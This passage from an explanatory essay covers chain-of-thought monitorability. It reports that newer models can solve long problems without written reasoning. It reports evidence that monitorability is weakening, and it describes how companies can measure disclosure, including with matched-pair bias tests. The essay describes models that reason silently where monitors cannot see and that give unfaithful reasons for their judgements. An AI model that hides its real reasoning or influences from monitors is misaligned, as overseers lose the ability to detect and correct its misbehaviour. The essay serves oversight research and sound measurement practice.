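AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without written working. According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested could only solve problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

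*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a separate test on a wider set of tasks. It estimates that the tasks Astra has an even chance of solving take people between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

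Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need serial reasoning, including puzzles and questions that require following a chain of links between items. The necessity account predicted that reasoning would be most faithful on these formal, multistep tasks.

Ordinary progress in training seems to be part of why models reason better without a chain of thought. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without a chain of thought. Some changes in architecture also helped. The researchers expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent, though they call the ability to reason without one an imperfect proxy for monitorability.

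*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) likewise reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

Something similar happens when a person's skill becomes automatic. Ericsson and Simon argued that practice leaves fewer steps to report. A learner driver may mutter "mirror, signal, clutch" because she has to think of each step, and a passenger can follow along. Ten years later, she changes lanes while holding a conversation. If the passenger asks how she did it, she can still recite the steps, but she may be repeating what her instructor taught her rather than recalling what she just did.

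Something similar can happen to a model during training. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability while OpenAI trained its o3 model with reinforcement learning. Monitorability rose overall at first and then held steady, but it fell on two sets of simple science and mathematics questions with hints. They think it fell there probably because the model had come to write less on those questions.

But the driver practises one skill for years and probably notices that it has become easier. A company that replaces a model with its successor may change overnight what the model can do silently in hundreds of tasks, without having to change its monitoring software. In the invented example, suppose a new model lowers the disclosure rate on software from 90% to 60%. The share of clean records that are affected rises from 1.1% to 4.3%, but the change looks like an improvement because the monitor raises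 60 correct warnings instead of 90.

A model that can work silently may still write out its reasoning, as many models do on easy puzzles. But the company would then be relying on the model's habit of writing things out, rather than on its need to.

### What a company can measure

Because unaided ability varies between models and between tasks, a company should measure necessity separately for each model and each kind of work, and again whenever the model changes. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models and 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and knowledge, and describes the tests as cheap to run. It urges AI companies to track unaided ability because that shows how much reasoning a model could do without revealing any of it to a monitor.

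Computing the necessity score requires correct answers, and moral questions and essay grading may not have answers that everyone accepts. A company could instead compare the model's immediate verdict with its verdict after reasoning. If the two agree on 97 of 100 essays, the written reasoning probably had little effect on the grades.

Companies can also measure disclosure themselves, using the code for scoring monitors and most of the datasets from the suite, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. But companies can't yet get a full set of figures from developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how often monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning helps monitors detect them. Its audit of Anthropic,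 OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them covers all four.

If a task has become too easy for a large model, a company could give it to a smaller one and let that model reason for longer. OpenAI found that this can make the work much easier to monitor, with a slight loss of ability and some extra computing, which together it calls a "monitorability tax". It trained each size of model only once and measured ability only in mathematics, science and coding, so the trade-off may be different for judgements about people.

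In mathematics, faithful reasoning may not be needed to know whether a result is right, because a computer can check a formal proof however the model found it. But the check won't show whether the model took the idea from someone else's unpublished notes.

Models have little need to write out their reasoning to judge people, and they may also have strong prior opinions, so their stated reasons are less likely to be faithful. A company can learn more from matched pairs of questions than from reading those reasons. Suppose it gives a model 500 applications twice, changing only the applicant's school, and the model shortlists 150 applicants in one version and 120 in the other. The school then made the difference for at least 30 applicants, apart from random variation, which the company can reduce by repeating the test. If the model cites the school as a reason for only nine of the 150, its disclosure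 rate is at most 9 out of 30, or 30%.

Guan and colleagues used a similar design to look for bias in recommendations about money, parenting and fitness. They compared answers with and without details such as the user's gender in the model's stored memories. For factual lookup, a company can ask a model to compare two things in both orders, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with rivers and films. Matched pairs reveal only the influences that somebody thought to vary, so an unexpected influence could affect both versions equally and go undetected.
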